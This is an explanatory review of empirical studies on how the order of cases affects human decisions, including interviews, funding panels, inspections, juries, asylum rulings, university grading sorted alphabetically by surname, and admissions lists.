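Radbruch and Schiprowski, in a 2024 working paper published in a journal in 2025, found larger effects in two selection processes. The first awards a prestigious study grant funded by the German government. At each of 312 weekend workshops, eight evaluators assessed about 48 first-year students, all from the top 2.5% of their school cohorts. Each evaluator held 12 one-to-one interviews and rated candidates from 1 to 10, where 8 or more was a vote to admit. The data include 29,466 ratings. The second is hiring at a large consulting firm, where evaluators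 usually saw three candidates in a day. The data for the firm cover 8,423 interviews.

Neither process had a quota. At the workshops, a fixed schedule matched candidates' identification numbers to evaluators and time slots, so the order of candidates was close to random. At the firm, the human resources department set the schedule. In both processes, a candidate's measured quality did not predict the next candidate's.

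Radbruch and Schiprowski measured each candidate's quality by averaging the two ratings the candidate received from other evaluators. These evaluators had seen different people beforehand, so the interview sequence under study had not influenced their ratings. The measure is rough, since its correlation with the interviewer's own rating was only 0.36 for the grant and 0.25 at the consulting firm. But they used it for both the current and the previous candidate, so the two influences can be compared. For the grant, an improvement in the previous candidate hurt the current one about a quarter as much as the same improvement in the current candidate would have helped. At the consulting firm, the proportion was nearly half.

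Grant candidates were about 15% less likely, in relative terms, to receive a yes vote if the previous candidate had received one, and candidates at the firm were about 40% less likely. The yes rate in grant interviews averaged 37%, but it was roughly 39% after a no and 33% after a yes, a gap of almost 6 percentage points. At the firm, the rate averaged 31%, but it was roughly 35% after a no and 22% after a yes, a gap of about 13 points. In the log-odds formula used earlier, the carryover is about −0.24 for the grant and −0.65 at the firm. For asylum judges it is about −0.13, even in the narrowest group of cases.

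In both processes, carryover was strongest at the start of a sequence. For the grant, it fell from about 10 points in the second and third interviews to about 3 points in the last three. A sequence of only three interviews ends before most of this decline can happen, so the firm's interviewers were not necessarily more biased.

Final decisions changed as well, although each candidate had three assessments. One additional yes vote for a preceding candidate lowered a student's chance of the grant by about 4 percentage points, from an average of 25%. At the firm, it lowered the chance of a job offer by 6 to 7 percentage points, from an average of 29%. The grant programme had told its evaluators to settle their ratings only after meeting everyone, so they could have corrected for the order.

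### A benchmark recalled from memory

Radbruch and Schiprowski explain their results as a contrast effect. An evaluator compares each candidate with a benchmark, and the benchmark consists of earlier candidates who come to mind. Their model, which builds on work by Pedro Bordalo and colleagues, can be written as:

*valuation = perceived quality + salience × (perceived quality − benchmark)*

The benchmark is an average of past candidates that gives more weight to recent and similar ones. Salience is how much the difference between the candidate and this benchmark stands out, and it grows with the size of the difference.

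For example, suppose a candidate deserves an 8, just enough for a yes. The previous candidate deserved a 10 and makes up half of the benchmark, and the earlier candidates, who make up the other half, deserved a 7 on average. The benchmark is 8.5. If salience is 0.4, the valuation is 8 − 0.2 = 7.8, and the candidate narrowly misses a yes. If the previous candidate had deserved a 4, the benchmark would have been 5.5 and the valuation 9. (This example keeps salience fixed for simplicity, although in the model it would be higher in the second case.)

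This explains why carryover weakens as the interviews go on. By the tenth interview, the evaluator can recall nine earlier candidates, so the most recent one counts for less. Carryover in the grant interviews also fell by about half when two interviews were at least an hour apart, and it almost disappeared when they were a night apart. It was stronger when consecutive candidates had more in common, such as gender or field of study, so Radbruch and Schiprowski suggest keeping similar candidates apart.

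The model also predicts that, if memories compete, a candidate's influence should depend on who else the evaluator could recall as well as on how long ago the interview took place. The data fit this prediction. An interview that had ended 45 to 90 minutes earlier had more influence if the evaluator had seen nobody since. Carryover from the previous candidate also depended on similarity. It was about 8 points when that candidate resembled the current one more than the candidate two interviews back did, and about 2 points when the previous candidate was the less similar of the two.

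### Panels that fund research projects

A group won't cancel out its members' reactions to the last case if they all see the cases in the same order. Criscuolo, Dahlander and colleagues (2021), in *The Sequence Effect in Panel Decisions*, studied 588 funding decisions by a five-person panel at a multinational professional service firm. The panel met on 16 days between 2006 and 2008 to discuss research and development proposals from the firm's staff. Most were small, such as a request for £48,000 to develop software that would predict how glass behaves in an explosion. One member introduced each proposal, and the panel then decided by consensus.

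The panel's secretary grouped the proposals by field and, within each field, listed them by surname or application number, in ascending or descending order, or in no particular order. Statistical tests found no sign that the secretary had sorted the proposals by features that mattered for funding, although the order was not strictly random.

The carryover was again negative. If the panel had just funded a project, the next project it supported received a 23% smaller share of the money requested. Late in a meeting, the reduction was 55%. It was also larger when the member introducing the proposal had a heavy workload or knew more about its field than the others. Criscuolo and colleagues suggest that this member's reaction to the previous decision affects how he or she presents the case, and so spreads to the rest of the panel.

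The 23% figure comes from a statistical model with many controls. The raw difference is much smaller. The correlation in the data implies that projects following a funded one received about 6 percentage points less of the amount they requested, compared with an average of 55% across all proposals, including rejected ones. The study also counted postponed proposals, about a fifth of the total, as unfunded when they came before the project in question. The direction of the result is therefore more certain than its size.

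### Quotas, learning and daily targets

An unofficial quota could also produce negative carryover, but under a quota it should not matter which of the last two cases the official approved. It did matter for asylum judges. Compared with decisions after two denials, the chance of asylum was 3.7 percentage points lower when the judge had granted only the latest of the two previous cases, but only 0.8 points lower when the judge had granted only the earlier one. Chen and colleagues could not show the same for loan officers, for whom an approval two files back mattered at least as much as the latest one. With only six files per session, there are too few data to settle the question.

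A limited budget could have had a similar effect on the research panel, but the firm often struggled to spend its whole budget, and the carryover remained when Criscuolo and colleagues controlled for the money left before each decision. Funding the project two places back had about half the effect of funding the previous one, and funding the project three places back had almost none.

A quota can also apply to a single day. In *Daily Horizons*, Simonsohn and Gino (2013) proposed that people who make a few judgments a day treat each day's judgments as a separate set, which psychologists call narrow bracketing. An interviewer who expects to recommend about half of all applicants tries to recommend about half of today's. After strongly recommending three people, the interviewer hesitates to recommend a fourth, even if today's applicants happen to be unusually good. Data from more than 9,000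 interviews for an MBA programme supported this idea, though only 31 interviewers had conducted them.

Gino has since faced accusations of falsifying data in other papers, which she denies. Many Co-Authors, a project that asks her co-authors who collected the data for their joint studies, includes this paper.

The German interviews provide some independent evidence for daily targets. Strong candidates lowered the ratings of others in the same sequence, even those the evaluator had met earlier. Radbruch and Schiprowski think evaluators probably adjusted their ratings after seeing everyone. A target could explain this adjustment, but not why the previous candidate had about three times as much influence as the average other candidate. A target should also matter most near the end of a sequence, when little time is left to balance the votes, but carryover was weakest then.

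Two findings count against another possible explanation, that evaluators react to earlier cases because they are still learning what standard to apply. If they were learning, the reaction should weaken with experience, but evaluators who had attended many workshops reacted as strongly as newcomers. Candidates whose quality was easy to judge should also have more influence, but Radbruch and Schiprowski found no extra influence from candidates on whom the other two evaluators agreed. Learning may have played some part on the research panel, where projects did better if they compared well with the average of those already discussed. The effect of the previous decision remained after allowing for this.

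Finally, officials may understand chance themselves but worry that others do not. A judge who grants four cases in a row may look lenient to a superior who commits the gambler's fallacy. This worry can't explain the results for loan officers, because their banks saw only an overall accuracy score, not the order of decisions. It could still explain the results for asylum judges.

### Expectation or comparison?

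The gambler's fallacy and contrast are much harder to tell apart, because they differ in what happens in the official's mind but often lead to the same decisions. Chen and colleagues favour the gambler's fallacy but say they cannot rule out contrast. Radbruch and Schiprowski favour contrast, though they say a more elaborate version of the gambler's fallacy could explain some of their results.

Both teams tried to separate the effect of the previous decision from the effect of the previous case's quality. In the simplest version of the gambler's fallacy, an official who has just said yes expects to say no next, however good the last case was. If officials are instead contrasting cases, an outstanding case should hurt the next one more than a case that barely passed. Among asylum judges and loan officers, the previous decision affected the next one, but the measured quality of the previous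 case had no reliable additional effect. In the German interviews, the previous candidate's quality still had an effect after controlling for the previous vote.

The German data are probably better for this test. Chen and colleagues had to predict the strength of an asylum claim from court records, which contain little about the applicant's story. If that prediction is poor, the judge's decision may be a better guide to the quality of the previous case, and a contrast effect would look like a reaction to the decision. But even a clear effect of quality does not rule out the gambler's fallacy, since people may expect a bigger drop in quality after an outstanding case than after a good one.

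Evidence on streaks is also mixed. In the German interviews, two yes votes in a row had no more effect than the previous vote alone, which counts against the gambler's fallacy. Moderate loan officers, however, were 16.5 percentage points less likely to approve a loan after two approvals than after two rejections, and only 8.3 points less likely after a rejection followed by an approval. The research panel also reacted more strongly after funding two projects in a row, though the difference was only marginally significant.

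The strongest evidence for contrast comes from the consulting firm, where interviewers gave separate scores for cognitive skills, such as mathematics, and non-cognitive skills, such as leadership and teamwork. A candidate's cognitive score fell almost three times as much when the previous candidate was strong in cognitive skills as when the previous candidate was strong in non-cognitive skills. A general expectation that a weak candidate is due would not produce this pattern. The non-cognitive score also fell more after a candidate who was strong in non-cognitive skills, but that difference could have been chance.

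The research panel's decisions don't fit neatly with either explanation. When Criscuolo and colleagues controlled for whether the panel had funded the previous project, they found that the next project tended to get more money when the previous one was better. This is the opposite of contrast, and they call it assimilation, in which an evaluator sees the next case as more like the last one than it is. But their measure of quality was only a prediction from features of the proposal and the applicant. Neighbouring proposals often came from the same field, so they may have shared strengths that the measure missed.

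The two explanations can also work together. An official who expects a weaker file may notice its weaknesses first, so the false expectation produces the unfavourable comparison. The kind of work may also affect which error is more likely. Contrast may be more likely in interviews, because an official can easily picture a candidate they met an hour ago and compare the next one with them. The gambler's fallacy may be more likely when an official works through a stack of similar forms and remembers little more than the last outcome. No study has yet tested this.

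The findings also differ on practical points. Experience reduced carryover among asylum judges and loan officers but not among the German interviewers. Carryover weakened over a sequence of interviews but grew stronger during the research panel's meetings. A night's break almost removed it in the grant interviews, but asylum judges still showed some carryover from one day to the next. It did not appear in the Lausanne law exams, where neighbouring marks had, if anything, a slight positive correlation.

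An experiment could distinguish the gambler's fallacy from contrast by asking officials, before they open the next file, to estimate the chance that the application will merit approval. Software that already controls when a file opens could show this question to a sample of officials. If their estimates fall after an approval, they are committing the gambler's fallacy. If their estimates stay the same but approvals still fall, contrast is the more likely cause. Answering the question might itself change how officials decide, so the experiment would also need a group who never see it.

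## Deciding in line with earlier cases: spillover and the wish to be consistent

Carryover can also be positive, with one harsh decision making the next one harsher. This could happen because the last case changes an official's mood or expectations, which spill over into the next case, or because the official wants to be, or to look, consistent with his or her own earlier decisions. This consistency motive could also cause a steady drift over a long sequence, which would be easy to mistake for fatigue.

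### Inspectors who have just left a dirty kitchen

Restaurant inspections are the clearest example of positive carryover in administrative work. In *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, Ibanez and Toffel (2020) analysed 12,017 food-safety inspections by 86 inspectors at 3,399 restaurants and other food businesses in Alaska, Illinois and New Jersey. The inspectors worked alone, usually visited one to three sites a day, and cited an average of 2.4 violations per visit.

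Ibanez and Toffel compared visits by the same inspector to the same establishment. Their estimates therefore show whether a restaurant gets more citations when its inspector has just come from a worse kitchen or arrives later in the working day.

| Circumstances of the visit | Change in violations cited |
|---|---|
| Each violation at the inspector's previous site | +1.7% |
| Previous site had deteriorated | +8.2% |
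| Previous site had improved | +1.1% (indistinguishable from zero) |
| Each hour already spent inspecting that day | −3.7% |
| Visit likely to run past the inspector's usual finishing time | −5.0% |

An inspector who comes from a site with ten violations instead of none will cite about 19% more violations at the next site. Inspectors reacted when the previous site had deteriorated, meaning it had at least two more violations than at its own last inspection, but not when it had improved by at least two. This fits the psychological finding that bad news has more influence than good news.

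Ibanez and Toffel propose two explanations. Staff who have just received a long list of violations may be hostile, and the inspector may still be in a bad mood at the next site. Or the inspector may conclude that local businesses have become careless, and so look harder for violations and find more. After a bad site, inspectors spent hardly any more time at the next one, but they cited more violations per hour.

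The carryover seems more likely to come from a changed expectation than from a bad mood, because it persisted overnight. Each violation at the previous site raised the number of violations cited in the next inspection by 1.6% when that inspection was the first of the following day, compared with 1.8% when both were on the same day.

The inspectors' cases did not come in random order. In an earlier version of the study, *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment* (2017), Ibanez and Toffel explain that inspectors had to prioritise sites by due date and group them by area to reduce travel. Neighbouring restaurants may share a temporary problem, such as a heatwave that strains their fridges, and comparing each restaurant with itself does not remove that effect. An inspector may also go through a strict spell, perhaps after a training course, which could look like spillover between consecutive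 inspections. But strict and lenient spells should affect the results in both directions, and inspectors did not react to improvement, which counts somewhat against this explanation.

### Fewer citations late in the day

Fatigue should make an inspector more lenient but a parole judge harsher. To cite a violation, an inspector has to notice it, recall the rule, write it up and perhaps argue with the owner, while passing the item takes no effort. The fall of 3.7% per hour fits this account. Inspections also became about 3% shorter with each hour already worked, and inspectors cited fewer violations per hour as well as in total.

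The drop near the end of a shift seems to have a different cause. When a visit was likely to run late, inspectors finished it about 4% faster, but the number of violations they cited per hour did not clearly change. This suggests they wanted to go home rather than that they were too tired to see problems. On these visits they cited about 6% fewer of the less serious violations, with no clear change in the "critical" ones that contribute most directly to illness. A case's place in the schedule can therefore affect the decision even when the official is not tired.

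### How many violations inspectors miss

An inspector needs evidence to cite a violation, so Ibanez and Toffel assume inspectors sometimes miss violations but never invent them. On this assumption, positive carryover makes inspections more accurate after a bad site, and a restaurant benefits unfairly when its inspector has just left a clean kitchen.

The study's main estimate is that inspectors would cite 11% more violations if the carryover were twice as strong and long days and late visits had no effect. That would be 267,315 more violations a year, assuming that inspectors visit each of about one million American food establishments once a year and that the three areas studied are typical of the country.

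The 11% increase in cited violations is a best case. It requires removing bias and also having inspectors react twice as strongly to violations at the previous site. Previous sites averaged 2.1 violations, so doubling their direct effect would add about 3.6%, or a third of the 11%. If each effect changed by 10%, inspectors would cite only 1% more violations.

Ibanez and Toffel also convert the 11% into 44% fewer hospitalisations for foodborne illness, based on an earlier study of Los Angeles restaurants in which a 5% improvement in compliance scores was associated with 20% fewer hospitalisations. The 44% estimate is much less secure because it extends the Los Angeles result to an improvement more than twice as large and applies it to every such hospitalisation in the country, including those caused by food cooked at home.

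### Juries at the Old Bailey

Inspectors may react to the last site without caring whether their decisions are consistent. The wish to be consistent is a more natural explanation for the verdicts of eighteenth-century juries. *Path dependency in jury decision making* (Bindler and Hjalmarsson, 2018) examines more than 27,000 verdicts from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, between 1751 and 1808. Each jury heard about 42 trials in a row and had to agree unanimously on every verdict. A conviction nearly always meant execution or transportation to a penal colony.

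Juries convicted 69% of defendants whose trial followed a conviction and 59% of those whose trial followed an acquittal. The log-odds formula gives a carryover of about +0.44 for these trials, compared with −0.24 for the German grant interviews.

Part of this raw gap could exist because similar cases came up together. Bindler and Hjalmarsson (2019) checked whether offences of the same type, defendants of the same sex or capital charges came in longer or shorter runs than chance would produce, and found that for the vast majority of juries they did not. After accounting for each jury's general severity and the recorded features of each case, they estimate that a guilty verdict raised the chance of another by between 6.7% and 14.1%, depending on the method.

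The effect came from the most recent trial and was strongest when consecutive cases were similar, as one would expect if juries wanted to be consistent. A jury that had just convicted one pickpocket would find it awkward to acquit the next on much the same evidence. But a capital trial affected the next verdict regardless of how the capital trial had ended, even when the next case was quite different. The jurors may therefore also have been reacting emotionally to what they had just heard.

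### Drifting towards the side that might appeal

The wish to be consistent could also affect a whole sequence of decisions. Plonsky, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in *Motivational Drivers for Serial Position Effects in High-Stakes Legal Decisions* that officials may increasingly favour whichever side is more likely to get a decision scrutinised, because scrutiny could reveal inconsistencies.

The more asylum claims a judge has decided, the more earlier decisions the next one could contradict. A contradiction matters to the judge only if somebody looks for it, and a refused applicant has far more reason to look than a successful one. When the judge is unsure, granting the claim is therefore the safer choice, and it becomes more attractive as earlier decisions accumulate.

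This account differs from the fatigue account on three points.

| | Fatigue | Avoiding exposure of inconsistency |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions drift towards | the option that takes less effort | the side more likely to challenge a decision |
| After a break | the drift at least partly reverses | the drift persists |
| With more experience | no reason to expect a stronger drift | the drift is stronger |

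Plonsky and colleagues tested these predictions on 386,109 decisions by US immigration judges and 20,796 jury decisions from eighteenth-century London. In both datasets, decisions became more lenient as the sequence went on. The drift persisted over breaks and was stronger among more experienced decision-makers. An earlier working paper, *Best to Be Last* (Plonsky, Steiner and colleagues, 2019), reports three controlled experiments in which laypeople became more lenient in the same way. Laypeople have no judicial reputation to protect, so if a wish to be consistent explains their drift too, they probably wanted to be consistent in their own eyes.

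The direction of the drift alone does not rule out fatigue. A tired judge might also find it easier to grant a claim if a refusal needs more careful reasons because it can be appealed. The drift's persistence over breaks is better evidence against fatigue, since rest should reduce fatigue but does not shorten the record of earlier decisions.

Other evidence from the asylum courts complicates this. Daniel Chen, a co-author of the study by Plonsky and colleagues, analyzes about a million decisions in the lecture *Can AI Improve Asylum Decision-Making?* and reports that judges grant asylum more often before lunch than after it. If leniency grew steadily through the day, afternoon applicants should do better. Both findings might be true if judges schedule different kinds of cases in the afternoon, or if many judges hear too few cases a day for the time of a decision to closely match its place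 in the order, but nobody has reconciled them.

The scrutiny argument also does not fit the Old Bailey juries well. English defendants had no general right to appeal a conviction until 1907, so scrutiny would have had to come from elsewhere, such as the trial judge or a petition for a royal pardon. The Israeli parole boards moved in the opposite direction, although a refused prisoner has more reason to complain than a released one.

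For food inspectors, both accounts predict the same drift towards fewer citations, because passing an item takes less effort and restaurant owners might challenge a citation. The timing favours fatigue, since inspectors cited most at the start of each day, when they were rested, even though their record of earlier decisions carried over from the day before.

The drift towards leniency can coexist with the asylum judges' negative carryover, since a judge may become more lenient over a sequence and still be slightly less lenient straight after a grant. The two effects probably have different causes, because experienced judges showed a stronger drift but a weaker carryover.

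### Pairs of legal cases

Researchers can only infer from court records that a judge or jury wanted to be consistent. The five experiments in *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* gave people pairs of similar cases and varied the order, which makes it easier to see whether one decision makes the next one more similar. They had 1,023 participants in total, nearly all laypeople.

In the first experiment, 199 people acted as judges in two court applications. In each, a hospital and its patient, who wanted to die and donate his organs, asked whether he could lawfully end his life there. One patient had multiple sclerosis and the other had long-term depression.

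In the second experiment, about 200 people acted as jurors in two murder trials based on a real case from 1884. In both trials, starving sailors in a lifeboat had killed and eaten one of their crew. In the "captain" case, the crew drew lots and the captain lost. In the "apprentice" case, the captain and the mate secretly chose the apprentice and killed him after he fell asleep. The table shows how often participants granted the application or acquitted the sailors, and their average rating, out of 100, of how acceptable the application was or how reasonable the sailors' defence was.

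| Case | Granted or acquitted when seen first | When seen second | Rating when seen first | When seen second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple sclerosis | 62% | 39% | 58 | 43 |
| Depression | 21% | 9% | 33 | 27 |
| Captain | 63% | 52% | 69 | 64 |
| Apprentice | 29% | 18% | 52 | 36 |

In each pair, the rating of one case moved by about 15 points. The other moved by about 5, which could have been chance. *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* calls the cases that moved more "labile" and the others "stable". The multiple sclerosis case moved towards the less popular depression case, while the apprentice case moved away from the more popular captain case. The apprentice case shifted the same way in a third experiment, in which 71% of participants convicted when they saw only that case and 92% convicted when they saw it after the captain case.

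The wish to be consistent cannot explain this result on its own. If people wanted their decisions to match, their judgment of each case should shift towards their judgment of the one before it, so sympathy for the sailors who drew lots should have made participants more lenient towards those who killed the apprentice. Instead it made participants harsher. Consistency also cannot explain why judgments of only one case in each pair shifted much without a further assumption, for example that opinions about the other case were too firm to change.

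The other main explanation, salience, is that the first case draws attention to a fact that people would otherwise overlook in the next. The captain case may have made participants realise that the sailors could have drawn lots, which makes killing the apprentice look worse. Salience can move a decision in either direction, and it can affect one case without affecting the other.

But if people only needed to notice the possibility of a lottery, telling them about it should have the same effect as showing them the captain case. Three experiments tested versions of this idea:

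- In the third experiment, a prosecutor mentioned the lottery in neutral terms. The conviction rate was 75%, compared with 71% without the prosecutor's remark.
- In the fourth, 85 students discussed the apprentice case in small groups, which might have thought of a lottery for themselves. When they then gave individual verdicts, 72% convicted, the same as among 29 students who had worked alone.
- In the fifth, the prosecutor told the story of the whaling ship *Essex*, whose survivors drew lots in 1821. The conviction rate was 68%, compared with 63% after a plain speech.

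None of these differences was statistically significant. However, the last result is weaker evidence against salience than it looks. When asked what the sailors could have done differently, 37% of those who had heard about the *Essex* mentioned a fairer way to choose, compared with 9% of the others, so the story brought the idea to mind for only about an additional 28% of participants. If noticing the lottery raises the conviction rate by 21 points, as the third experiment might suggest, the story should have raised it by only about 6 points, which is close to the observed rise of 5.

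Participants may also simply have been stricter with the second case, whatever the first had been, which would be a serial position effect instead of carryover. This simpler explanation fits the table, where all four cases did worse when participants saw them second. In the first experiment, the odds of a grant fell by about 62% for both patients, so the "stable" case moved as much as the "labile" one on the log-odds scale. The experiments cannot rule this explanation out, because no participants saw these cases after an unrelated one. Greater strictness the second time would not be a general rule, though, since the laypeople in Plonsky and colleagues' experiments became more lenient.

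People may not notice such effects in themselves. In the second experiment, 61% of participants said the first case had not influenced their decision on the next. Although 88% thought that each case should be decided on its own merits rather than in line with similar cases, 63% gave the same verdict in both trials.

Professional officials may behave differently from these participants. An experienced judge may be less likely to overlook a relevant fact, and has to consider precedent as well as personal consistency. An official with written criteria may have less discretion than a juror who has to decide whether killing somebody was reasonable.

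### What decides the direction

The direction of carryover in these studies may depend on how the official uses the previous case. Carryover was positive among the food inspectors, perhaps because an official looking for faults treats a bad case as a warning and searches the next one harder. It was negative in the German interviews, possibly because an official comparing candidates uses the last one as a benchmark. At the Old Bailey it was positive, especially between similar cases, perhaps because an official defending a rule has to justify treating the next case differently.

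This interpretation was made after the results were known, and no study has tested it. Bindler and Hjalmarsson similarly suggest that looking for similarities between cases leads to positive carryover and looking for differences to negative carryover.

The results for asylum judges don't fit this reading. These judges apply a legal standard and may have to defend their decisions on appeal, so they should be defending a rule, and their carryover should be positive. It should also be strongest when consecutive applicants come from the same country, because their claims are easiest to compare. It was strongest between these applicants, but it was negative. The reading doesn't predict anything if an official's task can be redescribed to fit each result, for example by saying that asylum judges are really comparing how believable the applicants are.

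Synchronised diving raises a similar problem. Its judges look for faults, yet a researcher writing for PsyPost expects them to show contrast. The judges learn to look for tiny differences between two partners, and the researcher suggests that they then look for differences between one pair and the next. This fits Bindler and Hjalmarsson's distinction better than it fits the idea that looking for faults always produces positive carryover.

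The type of work therefore does not reliably predict the direction of carryover. An agency that assumed its officials decided like Old Bailey jurors, when they decided like asylum judges, would correct its decisions in the wrong direction. It would need to estimate the direction from its own cases before making any correction.

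## The order of names, options and documents on the screen

If an official becomes stricter while working through a queue, who gets the stricter decisions is a matter of chance as long as the order keeps changing. If software sorts every queue by surname, people whose names come late in the alphabet are systematically treated more strictly, even though the official is no more biased than before.

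### Marking from A to Z

The best evidence that this happens comes from university marking, which resembles much casework in that one person judges a long series of similar files on a screen. Canvas is software through which students hand in assignments and instructors mark them. Its marking screen, SpeedGrader, lists students alphabetically by surname unless the instructor changes the setting.

Pei, Wang and Li, in *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias*, analysed marks that human graders gave at the University of Michigan between 2014 and 2022. They left out pass/fail assignments, attendance marks and assignments with very few or very many submissions, and used the time stamps on the marks to reconstruct the order in which each grader worked. Their main estimates use about 4.4 million marks from graders who had between 5 and 60 submissions to mark, and adjust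 for differences between graders and for each student's grade average, ethnicity, gender and several other characteristics.

Submissions later in the queue received steadily lower marks. The table shows the change relative to a grader's first ten submissions, in standard deviations of the marks for the same assignment.

| Place in the queue | All marking | Order unrelated to surname | Order from Z to A |
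|---|---|---|---|
| 11–20 | −0.05 | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| 21–30 | −0.08 | −0.10 | −0.15 |
| 31–40 | −0.11 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| 41–50 | −0.15 | −0.18 | −0.25 |
| 51–60 | −0.21 | −0.26 | −0.33 |

Georgetown University's *Unintended Consequences of Order of Grading* reports a gap of 3 to 4 points out of 100 between early and late submissions. Pei and colleagues scored graders' comments with language software and found that those on the 51st to 60th submissions graded were 0.14 standard deviations more negative and 0.08 standard deviations less polite than those on the first ten, even after controlling for the mark. The Hechinger Report, an education news site, gives "NEVER DO THAT AGAIN" as an example of the comments that students near the end of the alphabet received.

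To measure how much alphabetical grading lowered these students' grades, Pei and colleagues needed a comparison with similar students whose work was not graded alphabetically. In over 40% of cases, the grading order closely followed the alphabet (a correlation above 0.8). In about 20%, the grader jumped around the list, and the order had almost nothing to do with the alphabet (a correlation between −0.2 and 0.2). This "quasi-random" grading was the main comparison group. The researchers also used quizzes that Canvas grades automatically and work that instructors graded offline as comparisons.

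Students with surnames from A to E scored 0.016 standard deviations higher when graders followed the alphabet than in the quasi-random group, and students from U to Z scored 0.017 lower. UMSI's *Keeping up with the Joneses?* (2024), an article from the university's School of Information, converts this to 0.3 points in each direction, a gap of about 0.6 points in 100 between the two ends of the alphabet. The text of the study gives figures roughly ten times as large. A misplaced decimal point seems the likely reason, because those figures would imply a gap of 0.31 standard deviations between the ends of the alphabet, more than the 0.21 difference between the first ten places in the grading order and places 51 to 60.

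The gap between names is much smaller than the gap between places in the grading order because few students were graded as late as places 51 to 60. Even among U–Z students, only 3% of submissions came in those places. Across all the marking, 25% of U–Z submissions were among the grader's first ten, compared with 66% of A–E submissions.

A difference of 0.6 points will rarely change the grade on one assignment, but it goes the same way on every assignment, so it doesn't average out over a degree. Students with later surnames also got lower final grades in courses where graders mostly graded in alphabetical order.

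### How strong the causal case is

About 5% of graders worked from Z to A, and for them the pattern reversed. Students at the end of the alphabet did better than in the quasi-random group, and students at the beginning did worse. This is the most convincing result in the study, because the direction of grading would make no difference if students with late surnames were simply weaker or if graders disliked unfamiliar names.

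However, the grading order was not randomly assigned. A grader who jumps around the list may leave the weakest or most awkward submissions until last, which would exaggerate the fall in marks down the queue. That could be why the fall is steeper in the quasi-random group than overall. Late submissions could have a similar effect. When Pei and colleagues removed the last 10% of submissions to arrive, the drop in places 51 to 60 shrank from 0.21 to 0.18. The surname result is less vulnerable to this objection, because graders' habits would have to favour early names when they worked forwards and late names when they worked backwards.

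The evidence that late marks are less *accurate* is weaker. Students in places 51 to 60 were about 0.3 percentage points more likely to ask for a regrade than those in the first ten, and Pei and colleagues take this as a sign of worse marking. But they define a submission's place by the last time the grader changed its mark. If a grader raises a mark after a complaint, the submission moves to a later place, so some complaints may have caused the late place. The evidence from surnames is also mixed. In alphabetical marking, A–E students asked for fewer regrades, but the increase among U–Z students was indistinguishable from zero.

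The study cannot show why marks fell. The researchers mainly suspect fatigue, but graders may also have learned to spot common mistakes or become stricter after a run of high marks. The Lausanne oral exams showed no such decline, so it isn't universal. Whatever the cause, any steady drift in marks will produce a disparity between surnames if the software always sorts them the same way.

An ordinary fairness audit would probably have missed this disparity, because U–Z students had the highest average marks of any group of initials in the raw data. Only the comparison with a different marking order revealed their small penalty. The penalty also fell unevenly across ethnic groups, although the sorting rule doesn't use ethnicity. Asian students made up 31% of the U–Z group and 14% of the A–E group. For international students, the figures were 25% and 8%.

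### What Canvas changed

Instructors had asked for a random order years before the study. The user forum thread *[Speedgrader] Randomize submissions* quotes the company's earlier answer that a teacher "could effectively randomize the submissions" by sorting them by date or status. Date order isn't random, since students who hand work in late tend to do worse. Fewer than 0.5% of the submissions in the Michigan data were graded in date order.

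Canvas (2024) announced a random-order option in its release notes of 22 May 2024. A company spokesman told The Hechinger Report that the Michigan study had "definitely pushed that work to top priority." But the default is still alphabetical by last name, according to a help page from Instructure, the company behind Canvas. An instructor who wants a random order has to choose it for each course, and again on each new device. If instructors use this option as rarely as they used date order, it will make little difference.

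### Choosing from a list

Officials also choose among options on a screen, such as suppliers, expert witnesses, projects or search results. An official must decide every case in a queue but can pick from a list without reading to the end, so an option near the bottom may lose because nobody looked at it. Kim and Park call this "skimming" and suggest that it could explain some of the order effects other researchers have reported.

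There is little field evidence on officials, and no published study seems to randomise or rotate the list from which they pick a supplier, an arbitrator or an expert. The nearest evidence comes from Czech university admissions in 1999, when universities turned down about seven in ten applications. *Admission to Selective Schools, Alphabetically* (Jurajda and Münich, 2005) matched 116,479 applications with the applicants' surname initials and their scores in a national school-leaving test. Among applicants on the margin of admission, moving from the top of the alphabet to the bottom lowered the chance of a place by just over 2 percent. The initial of the *first* name had no important effect, as one would expect if admissions committees sort their lists by surname.

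*Alphabetical Order Effects in School Admissions* (Jurajda and Münich, 2014) reports that surnames made no difference for the strongest and weakest applicants. The paper suggests that a committee works down an alphabetical spreadsheet and has fewer places left by the end. Some schools may also hold oral exams in alphabetical order.

At least one department, at Charles University in Prague, used name order without any judgment by announcing that it would admit the top 30 applicants by test score and break ties alphabetically by surname. An official could give this rule as the reason in a decision letter, since the department published it in advance. The rule still creates a systematic disparity, because an applicant called Zeman loses nearly every tie. Jurajda and Münich compare a surname to a lottery ticket that a person draws once and then uses in many lotteries.

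The researchers could not find out which schools used alphabetical lists, so their estimate is an average across schools that used them and schools that didn't. The effect may be larger in schools that used them. Czech students with surnames late in the alphabet might also have differed from other students in some general way. The 2014 paper examines this possibility using test scores of younger pupils in the Czech Republic and Denmark, and the results support the view that the alphabetical pattern comes from selective admissions.

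The experiments with randomly ordered lists come from outside government and serve only as comparisons. In *Being in the Right Place*, Harris, Novarese and Wilson (2018) shuffled the order of new economics papers in email alerts and tracked which ones economists downloaded. The order affected downloads even though a paper's place carried no information about its quality. The results did not fit some of the usual explanations, such as fatigue from choosing or a belief that the best items come first. A paper's position on the web page listing working papers from the US National Bureau of Economic Research may also affect downloads. Miller and Krosnick (1998) found that the order of names on the ballot influenced votes.

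These comparisons are a poor guide to how a procurement officer will behave when required to read and score every bid. An economist loses little by missing a paper, and a voter may know nothing about most of the names on the ballot. The comparisons are more relevant where software lets an official take the first acceptable entry without reading the rest, as with a drop-down list of approved interpreters or a page of search results.

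In legal search, the software also decides what the official sees at all. According to Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Influence of Legal Case Retrieval Systems on Users' Decision Process*, China's Supreme People's Court requires judges to submit relevant cases from a search system before they decide. The researchers asked 94 law students, most of whom had passed the national judicial exam, to propose sentences for an injury, a robbery, a rape and a murder. Each student saw six earlier cases alongside each crime. The researchers had ranked the available cases by severity and varied the selection:

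- The control list had two lenient, two middling and two harsh cases.
- The harsh list had three middling and three harsh cases.
- The light list had three lenient and three middling cases.

Students who saw the harsh list gave significantly longer sentences than the control group. The light list had no significant effect. The experiment changed which cases appeared, not their order, so it doesn't measure a position effect. But it shows how order could affect sentences, because a judge who reads only the first six of thirty results sees only the cases ranked highest.

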